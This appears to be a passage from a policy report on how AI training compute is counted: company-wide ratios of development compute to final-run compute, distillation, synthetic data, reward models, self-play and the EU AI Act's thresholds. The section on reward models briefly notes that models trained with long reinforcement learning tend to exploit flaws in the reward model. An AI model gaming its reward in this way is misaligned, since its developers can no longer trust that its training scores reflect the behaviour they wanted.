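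The article repeats the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges, to carry this uncertainty through to the result. Each repetition uses one price and one utilisation for all of a company's models, on the grounds that these depend mainly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction and does not average out. Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty, because it involves generating many answers and uses chips less efficiently. The article gives utilisation for this stage as 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Using the appendix's range would roughly triple the stage's estimated cost.

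MiniMax's result depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. The company published too little about it for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They thought the median reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, but revenue is weak evidence about training compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent is too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove MiniMax's spending on Hailuo research. If the other models' final runs cost about $17 million, as the 12.2 percent implies, a Hailuo run at the top of its range would bring the share to almost half.

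The Z.ai figure may be too high for a different reason. Z.ai's disclosure covers computing services it bought from other companies but not the cost of its own hardware. Counting any experiments run on that hardware would increase total spending and reduce the final runs' share of it.

All three results are for whole companies rather than individual models. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Sora Turbo, the first reasoning models, models it never released, and research that contributed to later ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that went to GPT-4.5. Multiplying one model's F by ten to estimate its T assumes that every model used the same amount of experimental compute relative to its final run, which is unlikely when some were small variants of others.

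### Newer accounts and the effect of growth

Newer filings have not yet provided a fourth ratio. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access could have cost, the article finds that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. It gives no figure for final runs. Anthropic also told investors that it manages its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it divides them between workloads. Even if an outsider could estimate the cost of the final runs, dividing it by $5.93 billion would understate their share of development spending, because that total includes employees' everyday use of Claude, which is not model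 development.

The filing does show why the choice of time period matters. In the first half of 2025, the corresponding figure was at least $1.20 billion, so this spending grew about fivefold in a year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on all compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of that year. When spending grows fivefold a year, moving the spending period one quarter earlier reduces the total by a third and raises the apparent share of the final runs by half. OpenAI's projected R&D spending for 2025 was only 1.8 times the 2024 figure, and at that pace the same change would raise the share by about 16 percent.

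For a fast-growing company, the company-wide ratio of total spending to spending on final training runs is probably too high for the models already released. Much of this year's money goes to experiments for next year's larger models, while research for the released models mostly took place earlier, when budgets were smaller. The one-quarter delay in Denain and Wu's method corrects for part of this, but some experiments take place well over a quarter before release.

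### From spending to FLOP

Compute thresholds count operations rather than dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Denain and Wu explain that chips used for experiments stand idle between runs while engineers find bugs or restart failed jobs. During a final run, engineers work hard to keep the chips in use because any delay affects thousands of chips at once.

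For example, suppose that a company spends 10 percent of its R&D compute budget on final runs, and that these runs achieve 35 percent utilisation while all other work achieves 15 percent. If all chip-hours cost the same, then for every 100 chip-hours the final runs perform the equivalent of 3.5 hours at peak speed (10 × 0.35), and the other work performs the equivalent of 13.5 (90 × 0.15). The total is 17, so T/F is 17 divided by 3.5, or about 4.9, which is about half the spending ratio of 10.

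For a final-run share s, the general formula is:

T/F = 1 + ((1 − s) / s) × (utilisation of other work / utilisation of final runs)

The 4.9 is illustrative, because nobody has published the utilisation of experiments at any of the three companies. If experiments achieved the same 35 percent as the final runs, T/F would be 10, and if they achieved 5 percent, it would be 2.3. Chip prices could matter too. If researchers run small experiments on older, cheaper chips, each dollar pays for more hours but each hour provides fewer operations.

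Applying the formula to all three companies gives the following ratios. The last column assumes 15 percent utilisation for other work and 35 percent for final runs.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share of final runs | Total spending ÷ final-run spending | T/F, illustrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
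| MiniMax without Hailuo's final runs | $141 million | 12.2% | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | 4.1 |

The two utilisation figures affect the last column only through their ratio, so using 10 percent for other work and 23 percent for final runs would give almost the same results. Those figures fit MiniMax and Z.ai better, because 23 percent is near the middle of the range Denain and Wu assumed when calculating the cost of the final runs.

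The correction may shrink as training methods change. A final run that includes a lot of reinforcement learning has lower average utilisation, closer to that of experiments. If both ran at 15 percent utilisation and the final run accounted for 10 percent of spending, T/F would again be 10.

### Evidence from individual projects

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3. For each model, they assumed that total compute was between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. They did not count fine-tuning as part of the final run, so their ratio is slightly higher than T/F for the same project.

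They based this range on a handful of cases. OpenAI trained several smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14 percent as much as the largest version. This makes the ratio at least 1.14, and Cottier and colleagues think the true ratio was almost certainly higher, because the figure leaves out failed runs and all other experiments. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than that of the largest run. A study of Meta's AI infrastructure found that experiments took about half as much compute as training, which gives a ratio of 1.5. But the study counted some retraining and hyperparameter tuning as training, so the ratio to final runs alone must be higher.

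The most precise figure comes from BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Its final run used 37.24 percent of the project's energy, so the project used about 2.7 times as much energy as the final run. Cottier and colleagues attribute the remaining 63 percent to smaller models, but the five smaller versions of BLOOM that the project released can't account for most of it, since they have fewer than 14 billion parameters in total and trained on similar amounts of text. Prototypes and other experiments must have used much of the rest. Idle chips draw some power without performing any FLOP, so the energy ratio probably overstates T/F a little.

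The median of 2.2 is less well supported than it might seem from BLOOM's figure. Cottier and colleagues chose 1.2 and 4 as plausible limits and fitted a distribution whose median is the geometric mean of the two. They had no data on experiments for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. They estimated about $90 million in hardware costs for the whole of GPT-4's development and $40 million for the hardware and energy of its final run, but these estimates reflect the assumed ratio, so they provide no further evidence for it.

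The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo language models and publishes unusually full records, reported a lower ratio. Jacob Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, estimated that development had about half the environmental impact of the final runs, so the total was about 1.5 times that of the final runs. Their estimate covers a series of models and counts each experiment once, even if it informed several of them. Comparing the same experiments with a single model's final run would give a higher ratio.

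The ratio of total development compute to a single training run was sometimes far higher when models were small. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, 2019) reconstructed the development of a model that identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. A single training run took 120 GPU-hours. The project ran 4,789 training jobs over about six months, which took almost 240,000 GPU-hours, or 2,000 times as many. For the Neural Architecture Search project, the ratio was above 12,000.

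Researchers could repeat these runs thousands of times because each was cheap. A company whose final run costs $100 million can't do that, so it tests its ideas on much smaller models. This probably explains why the ratios for GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM are in single figures. It also means a ratio measured on a small model should not be applied to a large one, or the other way round.

The illustrative ratios for OpenAI and Z.ai, at about 4 to 5, are still higher than most of the project figures. This is partly because a paper about one model describes the experiments that led to it, while a company's accounts also include abandoned projects and general research. The project evidence behind the estimate of 2.2 is also older. It comes from models of 2020 to 2022, while the accounts cover 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI notes that companies have since kept building data centres while the growth of training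 runs has slowed, which leaves more chips for other work.

### How much compute does basic research need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined one part of the development compute outside the final run. He listed 36 techniques that Meta used to pre-train Llama 3 or that DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, he added up the compute of all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

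Most of these amounts are tiny compared with a modern final run. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the final run of Llama 3.1 405B. FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, took 6.2 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 techniques needed almost no compute, because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and researchers did not have to train a whole model to check them. About half of the techniques would still have been possible if a rule had limited each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

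Even if all 36 had taken 10^23 FLOP each, they would add up to less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's final run, so the first successful demonstrations of new ideas can't explain why companies spend several times as much on other work as on final runs. Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments that were never published. It also leaves out most of the later, larger tests of whether a technique works at scale, which he thinks may often need much more compute than the original research. These two kinds of work probably explain more of the gap, but no developer has published a breakdown that would confirm this.

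Barnett found that, among techniques that needed a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median project will use about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Ten such projects would then use about as much compute as a final run at the EU threshold.

DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 techniques that he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and other organisations paid for the experiments behind the rest. If T included all the research that a model depends on, whoever did it, the total for every language model would have to include the original transformer experiments and the earlier work they drew on. No company could calculate such a total. In practice, T has to mean the operations that a developer carried out or paid for, and the company accounts measure spending on the same basis.

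### When T is at least F, and when it can be smaller

Every operation in a model's final run is also part of its development, so by definition:

T ≥ F

If the final training run uses more than 10^25 FLOP, total development compute must also exceed 10^25 FLOP, whatever the ratio between them. But this is guaranteed only if both figures are accurate and cover the same work by the same developer, which may not be the case in practice.

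The reported F may be too high, either because the parameter count or chip-hours are wrong or because the estimate is off by an amount within the European Commission's 30 percent tolerance. Suppose a provider reports an F of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the true value is 30 percent lower, at 8.4 × 10^24. If experiments added only a tenth to that, T would be 9.2 × 10^24, which is below both the reported F and the EU threshold. Allowing for the tolerance, a regulator can be sure only that T is at least 0.7 times the reported F.

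The inequality can also fail when a developer starts from someone else's weights. Suppose a company downloads Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tunes it with 10^23 FLOP, after experiments that took 9 × 10^23. The training behind the released weights includes Meta's pre-training, so F is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If T covers only the company's own compute, it is 10^24 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of F. The inequality still holds if T also includes Meta's compute, so anyone comparing F and T has to state whose compute each one covers.

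A similar problem arises when several models share the same pre-training. Suppose a company pre-trains one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and makes three products from it, each with a further 10^24 FLOP of post-training. Each product has an F of 3.1 × 10^25, because its weights depend on all of the pre-training. Adding the three figures gives 9.3 × 10^25, although the company performed only 3.3 × 10^25 operations in its final runs. If it also used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for experiments and divided all shared work equally, each product's share of T would be 2.1 × 10^25, less than its own F. Denain and Wu avoid double counting by including the base model only once when a company releases both it and a fine-tuned version.

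### Why F puts no upper limit on T

A model whose F is below a threshold may have a T far above it. For example, if F is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, GPT-3's minimum ratio of 1.14 would put T at 1.03 × 10^25, which is already above the threshold. The illustrative ratio for OpenAI would put it at 4.5 × 10^25. The ratio can't be inferred from F alone, and a developer could run experiments for years before a small final run.

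The developer with the smaller F can have the larger T. If one developer has an F of 8 × 10^24 and a T/F ratio of 5, its T is 4 × 10^25. If a second has an F of 1.2 × 10^25 and a ratio of 1.5, its T is 1.8 × 10^25. The first developer used more than twice as much compute in total, but only the second has an F above 10^25.

Multiplying the final run's compute by a fixed number would not give a reliable estimate of total development compute. The measured ratios are based on different quantities (FLOP, energy or money), and some cover one model while others cover a whole company. A multiplier of 2.2 would be reasonable for a large language model from 2022, but it might be less than half the true ratio for OpenAI in 2024. The ratio can also change from one year to the next, as it probably did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

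An upper limit on T requires other information, such as how many chips a company had. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute in 2025 went to R&D. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100 equivalents over the year. Half of that capacity, running at peak 16-bit speed all year, would have performed about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. This is roughly 700 times Epoch's estimate for the training of GPT-4, but it covers everything OpenAI developed in 2025, so it is a very loose upper limit on T for any single model.

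## How do earlier models and generated data enter the count?

Experiments, such as Meta's small trial runs for Llama 3.1 405B, give engineers knowledge. Other work outside the final run produces something that goes into the released model. For example, Meta's code expert model helped generate programming examples used to train the released model.

Such a contribution usually requires compute at three stages. The developer trains an earlier model, runs it to produce answers or scores, and then uses those to train the released model. Only the compute from the last stage is certain to be included in final-run compute (F), and it may be by far the smallest of the three.

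### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary pre-training compares these probabilities with the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including plausible ones that did not occur. Each token then provides more information, so the student can learn more from the same amount of training.

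An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it preserved 97 percent of BERT's measured performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. The 3 percent covers only DistilBERT's own training. DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, so producing it took at least 103 percent of BERT's training compute in total.

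Developers now distil mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models. One of these, Maverick, has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to Meta. The 6PD formula therefore puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. For Behemoth, Meta reported 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, which gives about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

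A hypothetical example shows how much a student model's compute total depends on what one counts. Suppose the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10^24 FLOP. Its teacher has 200 billion parameters and trained on 25 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the teacher supplies probabilities for every token in the student's training data, it performs 400 billion operations (two per parameter) on each of the 8.3 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

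| What the count includes | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only (F) | 1.0 × 10^24 | no |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 4.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Student's training, teacher's outputs and teacher's training | 3.4 × 10^25 | yes |

Running the teacher takes more than three times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is ten times as large. A developer can avoid most of this compute by training both models at the same time, as Meta did with Maverick, because the student can then use the probabilities the teacher computes during its own training.

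The teacher's training still makes up most of the total, and that compute is hard to assign when a teacher has several students. If a regulator adds the full 3 × 10^25 operations to each student's total, it counts the same operations several times. If it divides them equally among six students, each student's total falls to 9.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. The developer could therefore lower every student's total by training more students.

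### Synthetic data and discarded answers

A developer can also have one model write text and train another on it. The second model then learns from the text without seeing the probabilities the first model assigned to possible words. Many developers call this distillation too, and it works even when they can reach the first model only through a paid online service.

Microsoft's phi-4 is known for the large share of synthetic data in its training. Epoch AI reports that generating this data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and calls the model a relatively extreme example. The 25 percent includes running GPT-4o but not training it.

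Discarded answers can push the generation share much higher. If the generating model and the trained model are the same size, generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so generation uses more compute than a single pass of training once a developer keeps fewer than one answer in three. DeepSeek selected answers this way for its reasoning model R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It had a half-finished version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. After it also removed hard-to-read answers, about 600,000 reasoning examples remained. If it kept one answer in four, generation took 8P operations for every token kept.

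About 200,000 examples of other kinds brought the dataset to 805,000 examples, averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to fine-tune several smaller models, which then outperformed their original instruction-tuned versions. For a student model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through 4.3 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. The training behind R1 took roughly 4,000 times as much. A count of the student's compute would include its own pre-training and this fine-tuning, but none of the compute used for R1.

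A small amount of generated data can improve a model a lot, at least on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent on it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning on generated data, which took about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. Small models still seemed to lack larger models' ability to reason flexibly across different subjects.

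Models now produce more than example text. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used models to create practice environments with tool descriptions, tasks that require the tools, and rules for marking the results. Models can also filter a dataset or add intermediate steps to a mathematics problem. Counting only the tokens in the finished dataset would miss most of this work.

### Reward models and other judges

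When an answer is easy to check, a short program can score it during reinforcement learning using almost no compute. For other tasks, developers often train a reward model to score the answers. Its scores determine the direction of updates to the released model's parameters, although no text passes from the reward model to the released model.

Epoch AI regards reward models as a substantial investment because a developer may generate millions of answers to train one. It notes that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This suggests that scoring answers well matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much compute the scoring took.

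To judge helpfulness during R1's development, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model with R1's architecture on 66,000 pairs of answers. If every answer had the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, the single training pass covered 1.1 billion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, that takes at most about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the pre-training compute behind R1. This figure excludes the compute DeepSeek-V3 used to judge each pair four times, and any earlier training of the reward model's starting weights.

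For mathematics and similar tasks, Guo and colleagues used rules instead of a reward model. They had found that during long reinforcement learning, a model tends to find and exploit flaws in a reward model, and that retraining the reward model takes considerable compute. DeepSeek therefore used a reward model only in the last 400 steps of R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. A developer that relies on reward models throughout would need more compute for them than DeepSeek did.

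Direct preference optimisation does not use a reward model, but it still involves other models. Erben and colleagues use the example of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 405B. A pool of outside models and Tülu itself answered a set of prompts, and a capable model such as GPT-4o graded the answers. The engineers paired better answers with worse ones, then trained Tülu to make the better answer in each pair more probable, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

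Training on the pairs and running the frozen copy took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. Tülu's average score on a group of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The 5 × 10^20 FLOP excludes the compute used for the outside models' answers, for the grading, and for training those models. Erben and colleagues doubt that even complete records would allow a fair count of that training, because nobody can reliably measure how much a better grader improves the model that learns from its grades.

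### Reused and merged weights

When a developer starts from existing weights, a correctly calculated F includes the compute used to train them. But the developer may report only its own chip-hours. For Tülu, these would cover the fine-tuning but not Meta's pre-training, which took far more compute.

DistilBERT's developers initialized it with every second layer of BERT before distillation. If F includes all training behind the released weights, it should include BERT's training, which makes DistilBERT's F larger than BERT's. The figure of 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the inherited layers.

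Reusing an earlier model also changes how many operations later training takes. Engineers who add image recognition to a language model sometimes freeze the language part, which keeps its parameters unchanged. Erben and colleagues point out that a frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six. The chip still performs the forward pass and carries the error back through the frozen layers, but it skips the two operations that would calculate an update.

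Merging combines several models into one, usually by averaging their parameters. If the models are versions saved during a single training run, averaging them adds almost no compute to that run. If they share pre-training but specialise in different subjects, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared part once and adding the compute of each specialised run. They acknowledge that this sum may exaggerate the merged model's abilities, since merging two models does not double what they can do.

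Erben and colleagues recommend a different rule when a developer uses several complete models to start a new mixture-of-experts model: count the largest component's compute instead of the sum. Ten components of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although training them took 9 × 10^25 in total. They argue that such a combination mostly draws on existing abilities. That is plausible just after the models are joined, but less so after much further training. They concede that a developer could hide FLOP this way, though they know of no evidence that this is common.

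### Self-play

In self-play, the earlier model is a slightly older version of the model in training. AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. Before each move, it searched possible continuations, using its neural network to evaluate about 1,600 positions. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game, which made the next round of searches stronger.

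Based on figures from Erben and colleagues, searching for a move took about 540 times as much compute as learning from it. Each of the 1,600 evaluations is a forward pass, while learning from a position takes a forward and a backward pass, or about three times as much compute as one evaluation. Dividing 1,600 by 3 gives 533. An architecture count based only on the positions from which the network learned would leave out 99.8 percent of the compute.

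Erben and colleagues would count self-play as part of a model's training compute, but leave out synthetic datasets that could also be used to train other models. A developer can train many models on the same generated textbook, whereas AlphaGo Zero's games were useful mainly to the network that played them, at that point in its training. The EU counts synthetic data more broadly.

Reinforcement learning on language models has a similar loop, but generation can take a smaller share of the compute. To train R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers in total. The model learned from both good and bad answers, so generation, at 2P operations per token, added a third to the 6P used for learning. If a developer combined language models with extensive search like AlphaGo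 Zero's, generation could again take nearly all the compute.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 builds, became famous for costing less than $6 million to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 of those hours. The report explains that the total covers the official training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (Ablation experiments remove or change one component to see what difference it makes.)

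Many people nevertheless took the figure as the cost of developing the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* questioned the number, then added a correction saying the problem was mostly the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated clearly what the figure left out.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) say in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling R1, a more powerful model. They say the $6 million figure omits the cost of training R1, which makes the project look far cheaper than it was. They call this kind of omission the "distillation loophole".

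The technical report confirms that V3 had such a teacher. DeepSeek used "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" to help produce reasoning examples for V3's post-training. It also trained expert models for particular subjects, had them generate answers and kept the best. For other kinds of examples it used an older model, V2.5. In DeepSeek's test on V2.5, R1's reasoning data raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2 percent but also made the answers about twice as long.

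Casper and colleagues are almost certainly right that the $5.576 million excludes the teacher's training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. That is twenty times the 5,000 chip-hours counted for V3's entire post-training, so those 5,000 hours can't include training a teacher on anything like that scale.

The omission may be small, though. Guo and colleagues explain that R1-Zero and R1 both start from V3-Base, the model produced by V3's pre-training, which the $5.576 million already covers. Training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the data for R1 took about another 147,000 chip-hours. If V3's internal teacher was similar to the released R1, adding this additional training would raise the cost by about 5 percent, to $5.9 million. Adding R1's full cost would count V3-Base's pre-training twice and give a misleading total of about $11.4 million.

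The internal teacher may have differed from the R1 that DeepSeek released a month after V3. If it started from an older base model, that model's pre-training is also missing from the count, and the correction could be well above 5 percent. The 147,000 hours also leave out unsuccessful attempts. Still, the published evidence for R1 doesn't support the claim that its training made V3 "far" more expensive. The research and experiments that DeepSeek said it excluded could easily have taken more compute than R1's training.

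DeepSeek's chip-hours also lower the compute estimate for R1-Zero itself. Epoch AI estimated that its reinforcement learning took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, but this training used only 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of V3's total. Its share of FLOP is probably even lower, because chips generate answers less efficiently than they perform ordinary training. This puts R1-Zero's F at about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP rather than 4 × 10^24. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning, so the gain per operation was larger than Epoch's estimate implied.

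V3 and R1 also show why a count that includes teacher models has to include each operation only once. Data from an R1 model helped train V3. DeepSeek then reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for R1 and had V3 judge some of R1's answers. If each model's total had to include the other's, the calculation would never end.

### Teachers that belong to another company

Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write data for phi-4, but OpenAI holds the records of GPT-4o's training compute. A customer knows how many answers it bought and what it paid, but not the model's size or the chips used, so it can't apply the architecture method or the hardware method. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the compute from what they know of the service and the market price of computation.

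Such an estimate would rarely affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company buys 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Generating them takes 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04 percent of the EU threshold. Training that model might have taken several thousand times as much compute. If every customer had to add the full training compute to its own total, a small company that bought a few thousand answers to adapt a modest model could exceed 10^25 FLOP.

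A new model can learn from earlier models even if its developer never buys their outputs. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and says it deliberately added no synthetic data. Yet Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. As more of the web consists of generated text, nearly every new model will learn from earlier ones in this way. Erben and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, and harder still to tell which model wrote it. A developer can't reasonably be expected to count compute that it doesn't know about.

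### Incentives to move work outside the count

A threshold on F gives developers a reason to shift computation from the final run to earlier models. A company could train three specialist teachers with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, then use another 9 × 10^24 to train a student on their combined outputs. The training would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but no single run would exceed 10^25. The student might well be weaker than one model trained with all of that compute.

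With one large teacher, the scheme works only if the teacher is unregulated. A developer who releases a teacher of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already has a model above the EU threshold, and the regulator knows about it even if the student looks small. The regulator would know less about a teacher that the developer never releases, if the law doesn't cover such models.

Exempting freely available models from the count would create another loophole. Casper and colleagues favour such an exemption because records for open models are often poor and anyone can use the models anyway. But a developer could publish its own half-finished model, download it again and count only the remaining training. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released openly within, for example, six months before the new project began. They also treat companies in a formal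 partnership as a single developer, so that partners can't split up the stages of one project.

The opposite rule, counting the full compute of all components towards every merged model, might discourage developers from merging even where it is useful. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds can steer research in this way, towards methods with a low official compute count.

None of these sources documents a developer choosing distillation to stay below a threshold. Meta had an ordinary commercial reason to distil Llama 4, and DeepSeek disclosed both V3's teacher and the limits of its cost figure. A regulator who sees only a low F can't tell whether the developer found a more efficient method, relied on a compute-intensive teacher or set out to avoid the rules.

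## What do the laws tell developers to count?

The EU's AI Act gives developers the most detailed instructions. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the time. Under the same article, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

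The article doesn't define "cumulative". Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, it includes computation for work that developers do before release to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. Read broadly, this would cover most of total development compute (T), because engineers usually run experiments hoping to make a model more capable.

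The European Commission adopted a narrower reading in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* of July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their download page listed no revised version in May 2026.

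### What the EU includes and leaves out

Providers, the companies that put models on the EU market under their own names, are responsible for counting compute. They should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning always count because they change the parameters directly. If a provider merges other models into its own or starts from existing weights, it must also count the compute used to train them.

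The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts too, even for samples the provider discards. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, since it needed the whole batch to find those 10. The Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can access because it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

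Providers do not have to count evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They can also leave out work that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as research into more efficient training techniques. The small runs that helped Meta's engineers choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B would fall under this exemption, even though the model might have been worse without them.

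The training of parent models (the EU's term for teachers in distillation) and of reward models is also exempt. This is harder to justify on the same grounds, because a teacher's answers and a reward model's scores affect the released model's parameters without any engineer learning anything from them. The guidelines give no reason for the exemption, but it may be that a teacher's training is hard to divide among several students. The exemption covers only training, so compute used to run the teacher to write private training data still counts.

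Discarded samples count, but experiments in generating data "that fail and whose results are discarded" do not, and the two will be hard to tell apart. Suppose a team tries five ways of writing mathematics problems, generates a million problems with each, and trains on the output of only one. The other four million could be discarded samples, like the 90 in the Commission's example, or the results of four failed experiments. The count for this work would be five times as high on the first reading as on the second. A provider would have a better case for the exemption if it ran small trials of all five methods and then generated the full dataset with the best one.

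The last exemption lets providers leave out calculations that are repeated to save memory. To calculate updates in the backward pass, a chip needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often let the chip delete some and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six, or a third more compute. Providers that use the hardware method have to check that their utilisation figure also leaves out these repeated operations.

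The annex also contains a narrower count for models without systemic risk. It covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is close to final-run compute (F). The Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose if this count exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model produces certain kinds of output, such as text. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. It isn't clear whether compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning contributes "directly". This matters most for systems like AlphaGo Zero, where search took nearly all the compute. Providers can't use the narrower count to stay below the 10^25 threshold, because they all have to use cumulative training compute (C) to check whether a model exceeds it.

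### A project close to the EU threshold

Suppose a company trains a large teacher model and uses it to write private training data for a smaller language model. The company recorded the following compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The EU threshold is 10 in these units.

| Work | Compute | F | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Post-training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
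| Training the teacher | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Experiments | 20 | – | – | 20 |
| Total | 60.7 | 9 | 10.5 | 60.7 |

The final run alone would leave the model below the EU threshold. Counting the compute used to generate its synthetic data raises the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. The teacher and the experiments account for more than four-fifths of T, but they do not affect this result.

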